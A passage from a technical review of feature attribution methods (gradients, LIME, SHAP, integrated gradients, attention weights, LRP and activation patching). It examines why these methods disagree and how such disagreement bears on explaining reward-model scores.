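For text, Krishna and colleagues trained an LSTM to sort news sentences by topic and set $k$ to 11, a quarter of the average sentence length. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, while random rankings of 44 words would score about 0.02. They describe this result as disagreement in over 90 per cent of the top features. That description is too strong, because a single inserted token can bring rank agreement to zero. Feature agreement is easier to interpret. It reached 0.61 between the plain gradient and gradient times input, compared with 0.25 expected by chance. Over all words, LIME had rank correlations of 0.4 to 0.6 with the other methods, and KernelSHAP had 0.2 to 0.4.

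For images, LIME and KernelSHAP had a feature agreement of 0.95 and a rank correlation of 0.90 when the features were large patches of the image. Two gradient methods, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, ranked individual pixels and had a correlation of 0.001. Both the methods and the units differ between these results, so they do not isolate the effect of either. They still suggest that ranking the sentences or phrases of a response could give quite different figures from ranking its tokens.

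Which methods agree also varies between studies. Krishna and colleagues found that gradient methods agreed well with one another on news sentences. Kamp and colleagues tested DistilBERT on sentence pairs and found that LIME and a Shapley method agreed most closely, while integrated gradients and gradient times input agreed least with the other methods. The studies used different models, tasks and metrics, so there is no way to tell which of these explains the different results. It would be unwise to assume that methods that agree on one model will agree on another.

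### Agreement as a test of quality

Jain and Wallace's argument also depends on the premise that a faithful attribution must correlate with other attributions. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), an extended version of the earlier paper, gives three reasons to reject this premise.

If LIME, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT do not correlate with one another on a transformer, attention cannot correlate with all of them, and no obvious reason requires it to match one in particular. This undermines the use of any single method as the standard, but it does not show that all the methods are sound, since one might be right and the rest wrong. Neely and colleagues acknowledged in their 2021 paper that accepting agreement as a test would mean concluding that at most one method is near the ideal. They took this as a reason to reject the test, but someone with independent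 grounds for trusting one method could accept the conclusion.

Similar-looking explanations can also have uncorrelated rankings. For one sentence from a film review, nearly all the methods highlighted the word "technically", and the heatmaps looked alike at first glance, but the average Kendall correlation was 0.01. This is a problem with correlating full rankings more than with comparing explanations, and the natural alternative is to use top-$k$ metrics. Neely and colleagues respond that no systematic way of choosing $k$ works across models and tasks, and that Krishna and colleagues also found widespread disagreement when using top-$k$ metrics.

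Agreement between methods measures their quality only if there is one ideal ranking for them to approach. When two words together make one sentence contradict another, it is unclear which word should rank higher. If several rankings are equally faithful, methods can disagree without any of them being wrong.

When methods share assumptions, their agreement is not evidence that they are correct. In the three-token example, gradient times input and leave-one-out agree perfectly, and both miss the evidence that $a$ and $b$ share. The 0.97 agreement between integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP likewise reflects the fact that one algorithm contains most of the other. Agreement between methods that compute attributions differently and use different baselines would be stronger evidence, though both could still miss the same thing.

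The two papers recommend different replacements. The 2021 version recommends diagnostic tests that check an attribution against the model's behaviour. The 2022 version suggests trying several methods and having people judge whether the explanations fit human intuition for the task, possibly alongside such tests. Human intuition is a poor test for reward models, because people often explain a reward score to find out whether the model rewards something that people would not, such as length or flattery. An attribution that correctly reveals this will look wrong to them.

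Neely and colleagues still think measuring agreement is useful for checking whether methods that are supposed to compute the same thing do so in practice. Their two Shapley approximations had a low correlation, so users can't treat them as interchangeable.

### Reward scores

No published study appears to have computed gradient, attention, perturbation and Shapley attributions for the same reward score and measured how well their token rankings agree. The classifier results make low agreement plausible, since reward models are transformers that process long texts, but they don't measure agreement for reward models. A classifier like DistilBERT is far smaller than most reward models and is trained on labels rather than comparisons between responses.

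Parts of the comparison exist. Koo and colleagues computed both LIME and Shapley-style attributions of reward scores, as inputs to reinforcement learning. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* comes closer, because its method replaces one attribution with an estimate of it from another family. To avoid a forward pass for every token, it approximates the leave-one-out change in score with the gradient:

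$$R(E) - R(E_{i \leftarrow \varnothing}) \approx (e_i - e_\varnothing)^\top \frac{\partial R}{\partial e_i}$$

where $e_\varnothing$ is the embedding of the null token. For the three-token formula this approximation is exact. For a real reward model it may not even preserve the order of the tokens, because replacing a word's embedding with that of a padding token is not a small change. The experiments judge the estimate by the accuracy of the language models trained with it. The ablations vary the null token, the reward model and the strength of the redistribution, and none compares the estimated ranking with the exact one. Such a check would directly measure the agreement between a gradient method and a perturbation method on a reward score.

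Nadaf compared an attribution with an intervention on two production reward models and found that linear attribution did not predict causal importance. That result concerns internal network components, so it gives no figure for tokens.

A study of a classifier has used the design that a study of reward scores would need. In *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*, Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026) applied SHAP, LIME, leave-one-out with a mask token, gradient times input, and attention multiplied by its gradient to a transformer of about 400 million parameters that sorts medical abstracts into five categories. They compared the top 20 tokens by absolute value, which avoids the problem with signs. Their measure was the Jaccard index, the number of tokens in both lists divided by the number in either. The mean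 was 0.27, which for lists of equal length corresponds to a feature agreement of about 0.43. Random lists from an abstract of 200 tokens would have a feature agreement of 0.1.

The figure is based on five abstracts, one per category, all correctly classified and chosen for their clear clinical vocabulary. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues conclude that methods from the same family agree more, because agreement was 0.31 between SHAP and LIME but 0.19 between SHAP and the attention method. However, the values for SHAP and LIME ranged from 0.14 to 0.53 across the five texts, so the pairs could easily rank differently on another five. They also link agreement to the model's accuracy, because the abstract from the category with 6 per cent accuracy had the lowest mean agreement, at 0.17. With only one text per category, the low agreement could equally be due to the text itself.

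## The view that the methods answer different questions

A plain gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to a token's embedding, while a Shapley value averages the effect of including the token across many versions of the response with other tokens removed. One can therefore be large and the other small for the same token. On this view, when the two methods highlight different tokens, both results are correct because they measure different things.

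### What must match before a disagreement counts

Sarpong and Commey turn this view into a principle. When two attributions of one prediction disagree, the disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share four choices:

- The value function, which fixes what score a response gets when only some of its tokens are present.
- The baseline.
- The path, meaning the route from the baseline to the actual input along which a method adds up changes in the score.
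- The perturbation distribution, which determines the altered inputs a method tries and how much each one counts.

Sarpong and Commey hold that if any of these choices differ, the disagreement reflects the choices and not the model. Researchers most often report comparisons of a plain gradient with KernelSHAP, which differ in at least one of them, so Sarpong and Commey would expect the two to disagree.

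The choice of path changes how the attributions are divided among tokens, but not their sum. Along any smooth path, they sum to the score minus the baseline's score, because that total depends only on the two endpoints. In the "New York" example from the first section, integrated gradients bring both words in together and split the point equally. A path that brings in "New" fully before "York" starts gives "York" the whole point, as prefix differences do.

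A Shapley value averages over all routes that add one whole token at a time, so it never evaluates the model on a half-present token. Integrated gradients evaluate it on little else. Suppose the score is $x_1 x_2^2$, where 0 means absent and 1 means present. With whole tokens this is the same function as $x_1 x_2$, and the Shapley values are one half each. Integrated gradients from the same empty baseline give

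$$\phi_1 = \int_0^1 \alpha^2\, d\alpha = \tfrac13, \qquad \phi_2 = \int_0^1 2\alpha \cdot \alpha\, d\alpha = \tfrac23$$

Both attributions are complete and use the same baseline. They differ because of how the score behaves between a feature's absence and its presence, where no real text exists.

The choice of value function can matter even more. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for "York" and ignores "New", and the two words always occur together in its data. If null tokens replace the removed words, "York" gets a Shapley value of 1. If plausible text replaces them, "New" alone is enough to earn the point, because "York" is filled back in whenever "New" is present. If the phrase is rare, each word then gets a Shapley value of about one half. The first attribution shows which words the model uses, and the second shows which words carry information about the score.

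Researchers disagree about which of these to prefer. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend fixed replacements for almost all purposes, because using the alternative confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland take the opposite position for risk management, arguing that fixed replacements test a model on inputs that never occur.

### Linear approximations over different neighbourhoods

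Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, give the view a more exact form. They prove that eight common methods all do the same job, which is to approximate the model by a linear function. What differs is the neighbourhood, meaning the set of altered inputs over which the approximation should be good, and the loss that defines "good". In their notation, $f$ is the model, $g$ ranges over a class $\mathcal{G}$ of simple functions, $x_0$ is the input and $\xi$ is random noise that alters it:

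$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\; \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

The distribution $\mathcal{Z}$ is the neighbourhood and $\ell$ is the loss. Some methods match the model's output, and others match its gradient. The table lists seven of the eight methods and omits C-LIME, which matches outputs under Gaussian noise.

| Method | Neighbourhood | What the linear function must match |
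|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | The input plus vanishingly small Gaussian noise | Gradient |
| SmoothGrad | The input plus Gaussian noise of a chosen size | Gradient |
| Gradient times input | The input multiplied by factors just below 1 | Gradient |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | The input multiplied by factors from 0 to 1 | Gradient |
| Leave-one-out | Masks that single out one token | Score |
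| LIME | Random masks, weighted by LIME's kernel | Score |
| KernelSHAP | Random masks, weighted by the Shapley kernel | Score |

For the "New York" function, leave-one-out gives each word 1, which corresponds to the linear function $z_1 + z_2 - 1$. This is right for the full phrase and for the phrase with one word missing, but it predicts a score of −1 when both are missing, where the true score is 0. The Shapley values correspond to $(z_1 + z_2)/2$, which is right when both words are present or both are absent, but wrong by half a point when only one is present. No linear function is right in all four cases, and even the best one is off by a quarter of a point in at least one of them.

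Han and colleagues prove a general version of this, the "no free lunch theorem". However well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, there is another where its largest error is at least the distance between the model and the nearest simple function. There is therefore no point in looking for the best explanation of a score until the user has named a neighbourhood, and the best explanation is then the one that minimises the loss there.

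They also propose choosing among methods by testing whether each one recovers the model when the model is itself linear. This is a sensible minimum, but a reward model is a transformer and not linear in its tokens, so a method can pass the test and still be a poor guide to a given reward score. Several methods, including DeepLIFT, fall outside the framework, and attention weights are not among the eight it covers.

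### A simulation where the baseline does most of the work

The theorem shows that methods can differ, but not which choice matters most in practice. Koenen and Wright approached this with simulated tables of data in which they knew the true effect of every feature. They sort the methods designed for neural networks into four groups by what they measure:

- Prediction-sensitive methods, such as the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, measure how strongly the output reacts to a small change.
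- Fixed-reference methods, such as gradient times input, try to divide up the prediction itself, with a reference point (usually zero) that the user doesn't choose.
- Reference-based methods, such as integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, divide the difference from a baseline that the user does choose.
- Shapley-based methods, such as Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, average over many baselines drawn from the data, and so divide the difference from the average prediction.

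Shapley values for text are usually computed with one fixed null token. When they are, they have a single reference, like the third group, so they are closer to that group than to the fourth.

In their first example, the outcome is the sum of four features (one of them squared) plus noise. One feature, $X_2$, has a mean of 2 and a coefficient of 1. The plain gradient gives $X_2$ a value of about 1, its coefficient, for every input. Gradient times input gives about 2 on average, its contribution measured from zero. Integrated gradients with the mean as baseline give values centred on zero. A typical value of $X_2$ therefore looks important when the baseline is zero and irrelevant when it is the mean.

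Koenen and Wright then trained 200 networks on data with twelve features of weak, medium or strong effect, and correlated each feature's attributions with its true effects across test cases. The reference-based and Shapley-based methods tracked the true effects in every setting, while plain gradients had correlations around zero for continuous features. But plain gradients almost perfectly separated ten features that mattered from ten that did not when the effects were linear, and methods with a single reference did noticeably worse. Koenen and Wright conclude that disagreement comes mainly from different baselines.

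For text this conclusion is too strong. Their simulated outcomes are sums of separate effects, with no interactions and no correlated features, as they acknowledge. In such a sum, if $h_j$ is the effect of feature $j$, then leave-one-out, integrated gradients and Shapley values with a common baseline $x'$ all give exactly

$$\phi_j = h_j(x_j) - h_j(x'_j)$$

The path and the order of adding features can affect the attributions when the meaning of one word in a response depends on the others. Otherwise, the baseline is almost the only choice that could matter.

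### The attribution contract

Language models add a complication because each generated token is both an output and an input for everything after it. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) proposes that every attribution should come with a "contract" of five elements: the score it explains, what it holds fixed, the output in question, the process that generated the output, and the tokens eligible for credit.

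Nguyen tested these choices by changing one at a time. The language model OLMoE-1B-7B answered 120 factual questions in up to 16 tokens each, and Nguyen used integrated gradients with a zero baseline throughout to explain each token of the answer. On average, 29 per cent of the total absolute attribution went to tokens the model had already written, 25 per cent to the question, 10 per cent to the system prompt and 36 per cent to the chat template's formatting markers. Someone who wanted to know which part of the question produced the answer would misread these figures, a mistake Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy.

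Removing the generated tokens from the eligible set also reordered the prompt tokens. Nguyen kept the generated tokens in the input at their actual values but took them off the integration path. The new ranking of the prompt tokens had a Spearman correlation of 0.63 with the old one, and the two shared 56 per cent of their top five tokens. The choice of score had an effect of similar size. For the same output token, rankings based on its logit (the model's raw rating of the token), its log-probability and its probability had correlations between 0.47 and 0.62. The method was the same throughout, so a bad method cannot explain these differences.

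OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. In its mixture-of-experts layers, a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks. The router's selection changes repeatedly along the path that integrated gradients follow from the baseline to the input, and each change makes the output jump. Gradients do not capture these jumps, so completeness fails. Across 60 questions, the median gap between the sum of the attributions and the true change in the score was 56 per cent of that change with 20 steps, 121 per cent with 50 and 47 per cent with 200. When Nguyen froze the selection the router had made for the actual input, the gap was 37 per cent with 50 steps and 17 per cent with 200. The same code was accurate to within 0.001 per cent on a linear model, which makes a programming error unlikely.

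These are results on language models, with one method and short answers. A reward model built on a mixture-of-experts network would have the same jumps, but nobody appears to have measured them there. The finding about scores carries over only in part, because a reward model has no vocabulary over which to normalise. Its nearest equivalent is the choice between the preference margin and the probability $\sigma(m)$. A plain gradient ranks tokens identically for both, as the first section explained, but integrated gradients need not. Take the margin

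$$m = 3\big(1 - (1-x_1)^2\big) + 3x_2^2$$

measured from a baseline where it is zero. Each token contributes 3 points of margin. The first earns most of its share early on the path, where the probability still reacts strongly, and the second earns most of its share late, when the preference is nearly certain. For the probability, integrated gradients give the first token 0.38 and the second 0.11.

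### Replacing a token and estimating the replacement

The difference between methods can sometimes be written down exactly. One such case is the gradient estimate that *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* uses in place of an exact null-token replacement. Let $d_i = e_i - e_\varnothing$ be the difference between the token's embedding and the null embedding, let $g_i$ be the gradient of the score with respect to $e_i$, and let $H_i$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the entries of $e_i$. A Taylor expansion around the actual input gives the score after the replacement:

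$$R(E_{i \leftarrow \varnothing}) = R(E) - g_i^\top d_i + \tfrac12\, d_i^\top H_i d_i - \dots$$

Subtracting this from $R(E)$ gives the exact leave-one-out value, and subtracting the estimate $g_i^\top d_i$ from that leaves the error:

$$\big[R(E) - R(E_{i \leftarrow \varnothing})\big] - g_i^\top d_i = -\tfrac12\, d_i^\top H_i d_i + \dots$$

The error depends on how far the null embedding is from the token's embedding and on how much the score curves in that direction. Doubling the distance doubles the estimate but quadruples the leading error term. If the score flattens as the embedding moves from the null to the token, the second derivative is negative and the gradient underestimates the token's influence.

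The leading term is a good guide only while the error is moderate. For the saturating function $1 - e^{-5x}$ from the first section, adding the second-order term raises the gradient estimate only from 0.034 to 0.118, still far below the exact change of 0.993. Second derivatives at the actual input contain almost no information about the steep stretch near zero, and they also miss the jumps caused by expert routing.

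A zero null embedding is likely to cause this kind of trouble. Models of the Llama family rescale every embedding to a standard length before the first attention layer, so shrinking an embedding barely changes what that layer receives until the embedding is nearly zero. Much of the change may therefore happen close to zero, far from where the gradient was taken.

*Unlocking Token Rewards* suggests that artificial null vectors (zeros or the average embedding of the vocabulary) may make the estimate less reliable because they take the input outside the training data. Its evidence, discussed in a later section, is the accuracy of the models trained with each choice. In the formula, the null vector enters only through $d_i$, because the estimate never runs the reward model on the altered text. An unfamiliar vector makes the exact score after replacement unusual, and the estimate also approximates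 that score poorly.

$H_i$ contains only second derivatives within one token's embedding. Interactions between different tokens don't affect the error, because leave-one-out and its estimate both keep the other tokens fixed. The two therefore agree perfectly in the previous section's three-token example, even though two of its tokens overlap. Close agreement on a real reward model would show that the score is nearly linear in each embedding, but not whether either method handles redundant phrases well.

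### How analysts of one reward model can part ways

Analysts who believe they are explaining the same reward score can make choices like these without noticing. One may explain the raw score and another the preference margin, which changes how much credit prompt words get, as in the "please" example in the first section.

Letting prompt tokens receive credit can also change the credit given to response tokens, so two analysts using the same Shapley software can disagree about a response token. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point only when the prompt contains "French" and the response contains "Bonjour". With the prompt held fixed, the Shapley value of "Bonjour" is 1. If prompt tokens can also receive credit, it is one half, because "Bonjour" is added before "French" in half of all orders, and adding it then doesn't change the score. Leave-one-out gives "Bonjour" 1 either way.

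Methods that agree on individual tokens can disagree when they use different units of analysis. Suppose a response earns a point only if three tokens are all present, two in its first sentence and one in its second. Shapley values and integrated gradients from an empty baseline both give each token a third of the point. Summing these values by sentence gives two thirds to the first sentence and one third to the second, while computing Shapley values with sentences as the units gives one half to each, and both calculations are correct.

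The last choice is between a padding baseline and a zero baseline. Gradient times input implicitly uses a zero baseline and gives token $i$ a score of $g_i^\top e_i$. The gradient estimate with a padding token gives it $g_i^\top e_i - g_i^\top e_\varnothing$. The two can rank tokens differently because $g_i$ varies by position, so the subtracted term does too. For example, if one token has $g_i^\top e_i = 0.8$ and $g_i^\top e_\varnothing = 0.5$, and another has 0.6 and 0.1 for the same terms, the first ranks higher under the zero baseline. Under the padding baseline their scores are 0.3 and 0.5, so the second ranks higher.

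### Where the view runs out

The view explains the gap between gradients and Shapley values well. Saturation alone can produce this gap, even when neither method is defective.

This view goes too far in treating such gaps as uninformative about the model. Leave-one-out, integrated gradients and Shapley values with a common baseline would all agree if the reward score were linear in its tokens, so a disagreement among them is evidence that it is not. In the three-token example, leave-one-out and the Shapley value differ by 1.25 for each of the two overlapping tokens, which is half of the 2.5 points by which the overlap reduces their combined contribution. That gap measures a property of the reward function. Sarpong and Commey are right that it does not show either method to be wrong, but their principle is a stronger claim than that.

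This view is harder to defend when two methods are meant to estimate the same thing. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate Shapley values, but Neely and colleagues found that they barely correlated on DistilBERT. A defender can point out that Deep-SHAP inherits DeepLIFT's rules for passing credit backwards. These rules come close to integrated gradients only in networks without attention layers or skip connections, and a transformer has both. Sarpong and Commey list such propagation rules among the choices that define a method, although their principle leaves them out.

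But any two algorithms that give different numbers compute different things in some sense, so if every difference in procedure counts as a different question, no attribution could ever be mistaken. Someone who runs Deep-SHAP wants Shapley values, and output that is far from them is a bad approximation. A gradient estimate that misses nearly all of a saturated token's influence is also a bad approximation. Integrated gradients do not meet their own definition when they miss 47 per cent of the change they are supposed to divide, and freezing the router reduces the shortfall without removing it. Han and colleagues point out that LIME implementations fit a small number of altered inputs without checking the fit on others, so part of any disagreement with LIME may be due to overfitting.

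The view also does not determine which question a user should ask, and Nguyen acknowledges that the contract does not prescribe one. Sometimes the user's purpose is enough to decide. For example, a developer who suspects that a response won a comparison because of a flattering paragraph can remove the whole paragraph and see whether the margin changes sign. The question "Why did this response score well?" is much less specific. It is equally compatible with substituting a fixed null token or plausible replacement text, and these two methods will give different answers if the reward model ignores "New" but rewards "York".

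## The view that some attributions are wrong and intervention shows which

If an attribution gives a flattering sentence 2 points of a reward score, a developer will expect deleting the sentence to lower the score by about 2 points. If the score doesn't move, the developer has drawn a false conclusion, whatever formula produced the 2. People who take a stricter view of disagreement consider this a failure of the method. They hold that an explanation of a score should predict what happens when someone changes the input or the computation, and that researchers should drop methods whose predictions fail.

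Most people compute attributions to learn what to edit in a response or what to fix in a reward model, and anyone can measure the effects of an edit. This is an objection to Sarpong and Commey's view that it is usually ill-posed to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct, because the question amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

### Deleting tokens to test a ranking

The usual tests delete tokens according to their rank. Let $N$ be the set of all tokens, $T_k$ the $k$ tokens with the highest attributions, and $v(S)$ the score when only the tokens in $S$ are present. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are

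$$\text{Comp}(k) = v(N) - v(N \setminus T_k), \qquad \text{Suff}(k) = v(N) - v(T_k)$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in score after deleting the top $k$ tokens, and it should be large. Sufficiency is the drop when only those tokens remain, and it should be small. Researchers often average both over several values of $k$.

These tests come from work on classifiers, where the score is the probability of the predicted class. On a reward score, $T_k$ should contain the tokens with the highest signed attributions. If it contained those with the largest absolute values, a method that correctly identified an insult as lowering the score would have lower comprehensiveness as a result, because deleting the insult raises the score.

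The three-token response from the second section, with $R = 3a + 2b + c - 2.5ab$, gives these results for $k = 1$:

| Attribution | Top token | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | $c$ | 1 | 2.5 |
| Shapley value or prefix difference | $a$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Attention weight | $b$ | −0.5 | 1.5 |

Leave-one-out ranks first on comprehensiveness and last on sufficiency, behind even the invented attention weights. Measurement error can't explain this, because the function is known exactly and every deletion is exact. No method can beat leave-one-out on comprehensiveness at $k = 1$ if the test uses the same null token, because leave-one-out ranks tokens by the quantity the test measures. A deletion test therefore favours methods that define importance the way the test does. It also requires scoring texts with tokens deleted, which may be unlike anything the model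 saw in training.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that deletes the whole text step by step, starting from the highest-ranked token and recording the model's output after each deletion. It then repeats the process from the lowest-ranked token. With a good ranking, the output falls early in the first pass and late in the second, so the paper reports the difference between the areas under the two curves.

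A good result on any of these tests shows that the attribution matches the model, not that it matches what people prefer. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists methods that give importance to suppressor variables, including Shapley values, LIME, integrated gradients and a deletion test. Suppressor variables are inputs that have no statistical association with the target but help a model cancel noise in other inputs. Suppose people prefer responses that are dense with facts, and a reward model estimates density by counting facts and correcting for length. Length alone may be unrelated to preference, but changing it changes the score. An intervention will correctly show that the model uses length, from which a careless reader will conclude that people care about it.

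### Attention weights under intervention

The best-known dispute about explanation and intervention concerns attention. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reported the weak correlations described in the second section and also intervened on the attention weights. In one negative film review, their LSTM classifier attended mostly to the word "waste". They changed the weights so that it attended mostly to "was", left everything else alone, and got the same prediction. Shuffling the weights at random changed the prediction by a median of 0.006. They argued that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible, so highlighting either is misleading.

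Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but disputed this second argument. A classifier learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with all its other parameters. Jain and Wallace instead overwrote the weights separately for each film review, which gave them about 179 free numbers to reproduce a single output. Their success is therefore unsurprising, and it does not show that any trained model would attend that way. Wiegreffe and Pinter also pointed out that an explanation need not be the only possible one.

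They proposed interventions of their own. Fixing all attention weights at the same value barely lowered a news classifier's F1 score (a measure of accuracy), from 0.964 to 0.960, so the news dataset can't show whether attention explains anything. They also gave the LSTM's attention weights to a simpler model that reads each word without its context. On hospital records of diabetes, the simpler model reached an F1 of 0.753 with these weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.404 with equal weights.

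Finally, they succeeded in training whole models to predict the same labels with different attention. That attention was less extreme than the overwritten weights, and the simpler model did poorly when guided by it on three of four datasets. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that this kind of training failed to produce different attention on question answering and on inference between sentences.

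Both sides accepted intervention as the test but disagreed about which intervention is fair. Part of what Jain and Wallace found probably arises because an LSTM's hidden state at one word also holds information about other words, so the model can often get the same evidence from another position. Their own comparison supports this, since on film reviews the Kendall correlation between attention and gradients was about 0.37 in the LSTM but about 0.65 in a model that processes each word separately.

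Mixing is also a problem for a recent study that used attention to interpret a reward model. Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Context*, trained an eight-billion-parameter reward model on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies. They measured how the final position divides its attention over the input and concluded that the model neglects the context, meaning the prompt and any earlier conversation.

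Depending on the layers, 60 to 89 per cent of the attention went to two special tokens, one at the start of the input and one that closes the prompt. The response received 6 to 20 per cent and the prompt 5 to 22 per cent. Dou and colleagues split the prompt into five segments, so each segment's share looks much smaller than the response's. Together, the segments received more than the response in most groups of layers.

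Reading these shares as neglect of the prompt assumes that information about the prompt stays at the prompt's own tokens. The special token that closes the prompt comes after all of it, so its hidden state can summarize the whole prompt, and this token received 27 to 40 per cent of the attention. The response tokens' hidden states can also contain information from the prompt. It is equally possible that the special token contributes almost nothing, because attention weights don't account for the vectors they multiply. Replacing that token's hidden state with one from another prompt would distinguish the two cases.

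Dou and colleagues did intervene on the text, deleting the prompt bit by bit from its beginning. With 90 per cent of the prompt gone, the model still picked the preferred response 68.5 per cent of the time, down from 72.0. They call this a shortcut, in which the model judges the response largely without its context. But their analysis of the dataset shows that the segments relevant to judging a response tend to be near the end of the prompt, which this procedure deletes last. Deleting another 7 per cent lowered accuracy to 61.8 per cent, a loss nearly twice that from the first 90. This reward model therefore depends heavily on the last tenth of the prompt, which is nearly sufficient for its judgments.

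They also edited prompts by hand so that a good response no longer fitted, and the response still scored high, rising from 2.87 to 2.95 in their example. This is closer to the test that the interventionist view requires, because it changes exactly the content that should matter. But the two scores belong to different prompts, and the offset $C(x)$ from the first section can differ between them, so the response may have fallen well behind a better-fitting one even though its raw score rose. Testing the preference margin would avoid this problem.

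The claim that the model attends more to the context when it judges correctly has weaker support. In the published comparison, the attention shares add up to about 1 across the prompt's segments for both correct and incorrect judgments, so they show how attention is spread within the prompt but not how much the prompt receives. Dou and colleagues then trained reward models to attend more to segments that another language model had marked as relevant, and report better results. This supports using the training method, but the markings are extra supervision about what matters, so the improvement doesn't confirm that the model had neglected the segments that received little attention.

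### Swapping activations inside a reward model

Nadaf tests attributions by changing a reward model's computation instead of its text. Each of the 32 layers in his two models contains an attention sublayer and an MLP, a small network that processes every position separately. These 64 components each add a vector to the hidden state, which gives the sum over layers that the first section mentioned:

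$$r = w^\top h_{\text{embed}} + \sum_{\ell}\big(w^\top \text{attn}^{(\ell)} + w^\top \text{mlp}^{(\ell)}\big) + b$$

Here $h_{\text{embed}}$ is the last token's embedding, and every vector is taken at the final position. A component's linear attribution for a preference pair is its term for the chosen response minus its term for the rejected one. Nadaf intervenes by activation patching: he runs the model on the chosen response, replaces one component's output with its output on the rejected response, and measures how much the score changes.

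The models are the Skywork model from the first section and ArmoRM-Llama-3-8B-v0.1, and the pairs come from RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models. Nadaf computed linear attributions on about 695 pairs per model. Patching all components takes about half an hour per pair, so he compared the attributions with the patching effects on only one pair in each of three dimensions, ranking the components by absolute value.

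| Dimension of the pair | Spearman correlation on Skywork (p-value) | Spearman correlation on ArmoRM (p-value) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 (0.0002) | −0.282 (0.024) |
| Correctness | −0.255 (0.042) | +0.125 (0.325) |
| Safety | −0.067 (0.598) | +0.075 (0.556) |

Four of the six correlations are negative, including all three with a p-value below 0.05, although Nadaf's caption gives these counts as three and two. The mean correlation is −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs had the largest attributions, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points. The first two MLPs and the first attention sublayer had the largest patching effects, at 30.31, 11.53 and 6.09 points.

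Nadaf's explanation is redundancy. If several paths through the network supply the same evidence, losing one doesn't lower the score, but later layers can't replace what the earliest layers provide. A toy network with three components shows how this can reverse a ranking. An early component detects that the answer is correct but writes nothing in the direction of $w$. A middle component reads this signal and adds 2 points, and a late component reads it too but adds 2 points only if the middle one hasn't. The linear attributions are 0, 2 and 0, so the middle component gets all the credit. Knocking it out changes nothing, because the late component adds the 2 points instead, but knocking out the early component lowers the score by 2. The knockout effects are therefore 2, 0 and 0.

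This explanation can't be complete, because only a normalisation step and the reward head follow the last MLP, so no later component can compensate for a change in its output. Swapping that output at the final position should therefore change the score by roughly the MLP's attribution, which is 5.60 points on the helpfulness pair, but Nadaf reports effects near zero for the late MLPs.

A mismatch between the two procedures would explain this. Linear attribution uses only the final position. Nadaf's patching procedure copies a component's output at every position that the two texts share, counting from the start, so it leaves out the chosen response's final position when that response is longer. Patching the last MLP then has no effect, because no information moves between positions after that layer. Early components don't have this problem, because later attention layers carry their changes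 to the final position. Nadaf does not consider this possibility.

Another of his experiments suggests that the two kinds of measure agree when they use the same position. He added directions for six concepts, such as agreement and verbosity, to the hidden state at the final position, by default in the last layer. On Skywork, adding each direction changed the score by between 2.8 and 3.0 times the concept's alignment with $w$.

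The large effects of early components also need careful interpretation. Replacing the whole chosen response with the rejected one would lower the score by exactly the margin, which averaged 6.4 points on helpfulness pairs. An effect of 30 points from a single MLP suggests that patching mixed activations from the two texts in a combination the network had never processed, and does not mean that the MLP accounts for 30 points of preference.

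The sample is also very small. The six correlations seem to come from three pairs, each scored by both models, and the p-values are calculated as if the 64 components of one network on one pair were independent observations. ArmoRM combines 19 objectives with weights that depend on the prompt. Nadaf replaced those weights with a plain average, so the ArmoRM figures describe an approximation of its score. The work is a single-author preprint.

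It is also about components, and a method can fail on components without failing on tokens. The equivalent for tokens is two phrases that supply the same evidence, like "Certainly!" and "Of course!" in the three-token response. Nadaf's advice to use linear attribution for exploration and patching for causal claims is still sensible, because the sum above gives exactly what each component adds at the end but does not predict what happens when a component changes.

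### When two interventions disagree

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes a model's output backwards through the network. At each layer, every unit divides the relevance it has received among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, so the total stays the same. Attention complicates this because it multiplies attention weights by value vectors, and both depend on the input. The variant AttnLRP splits the relevance equally between the two, while CP-LRP treats the weights as constants and passes all the relevance through the values.

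You et al. compared both variants with leave-one-out on BERT-base, a 12-layer transformer, fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. SST consists of single sentences and IMDB of full reviews. The correlations below are Pearson correlations, which compare attribution values rather than ranks. The deletion score is the difference between the two deletion curves, and higher is better.

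| Method | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: deletion score | IMDB: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB: deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

You et al. take leave-one-out as the reference and conclude that AttnLRP's treatment of the attention weights introduces error. AttnLRP approximates the softmax (the function that turns raw attention scores into weights) with a straight line around its current value, and removing a token can move the weights far from that value. Switching to CP-LRP's rule helped most in the middle and later layers.

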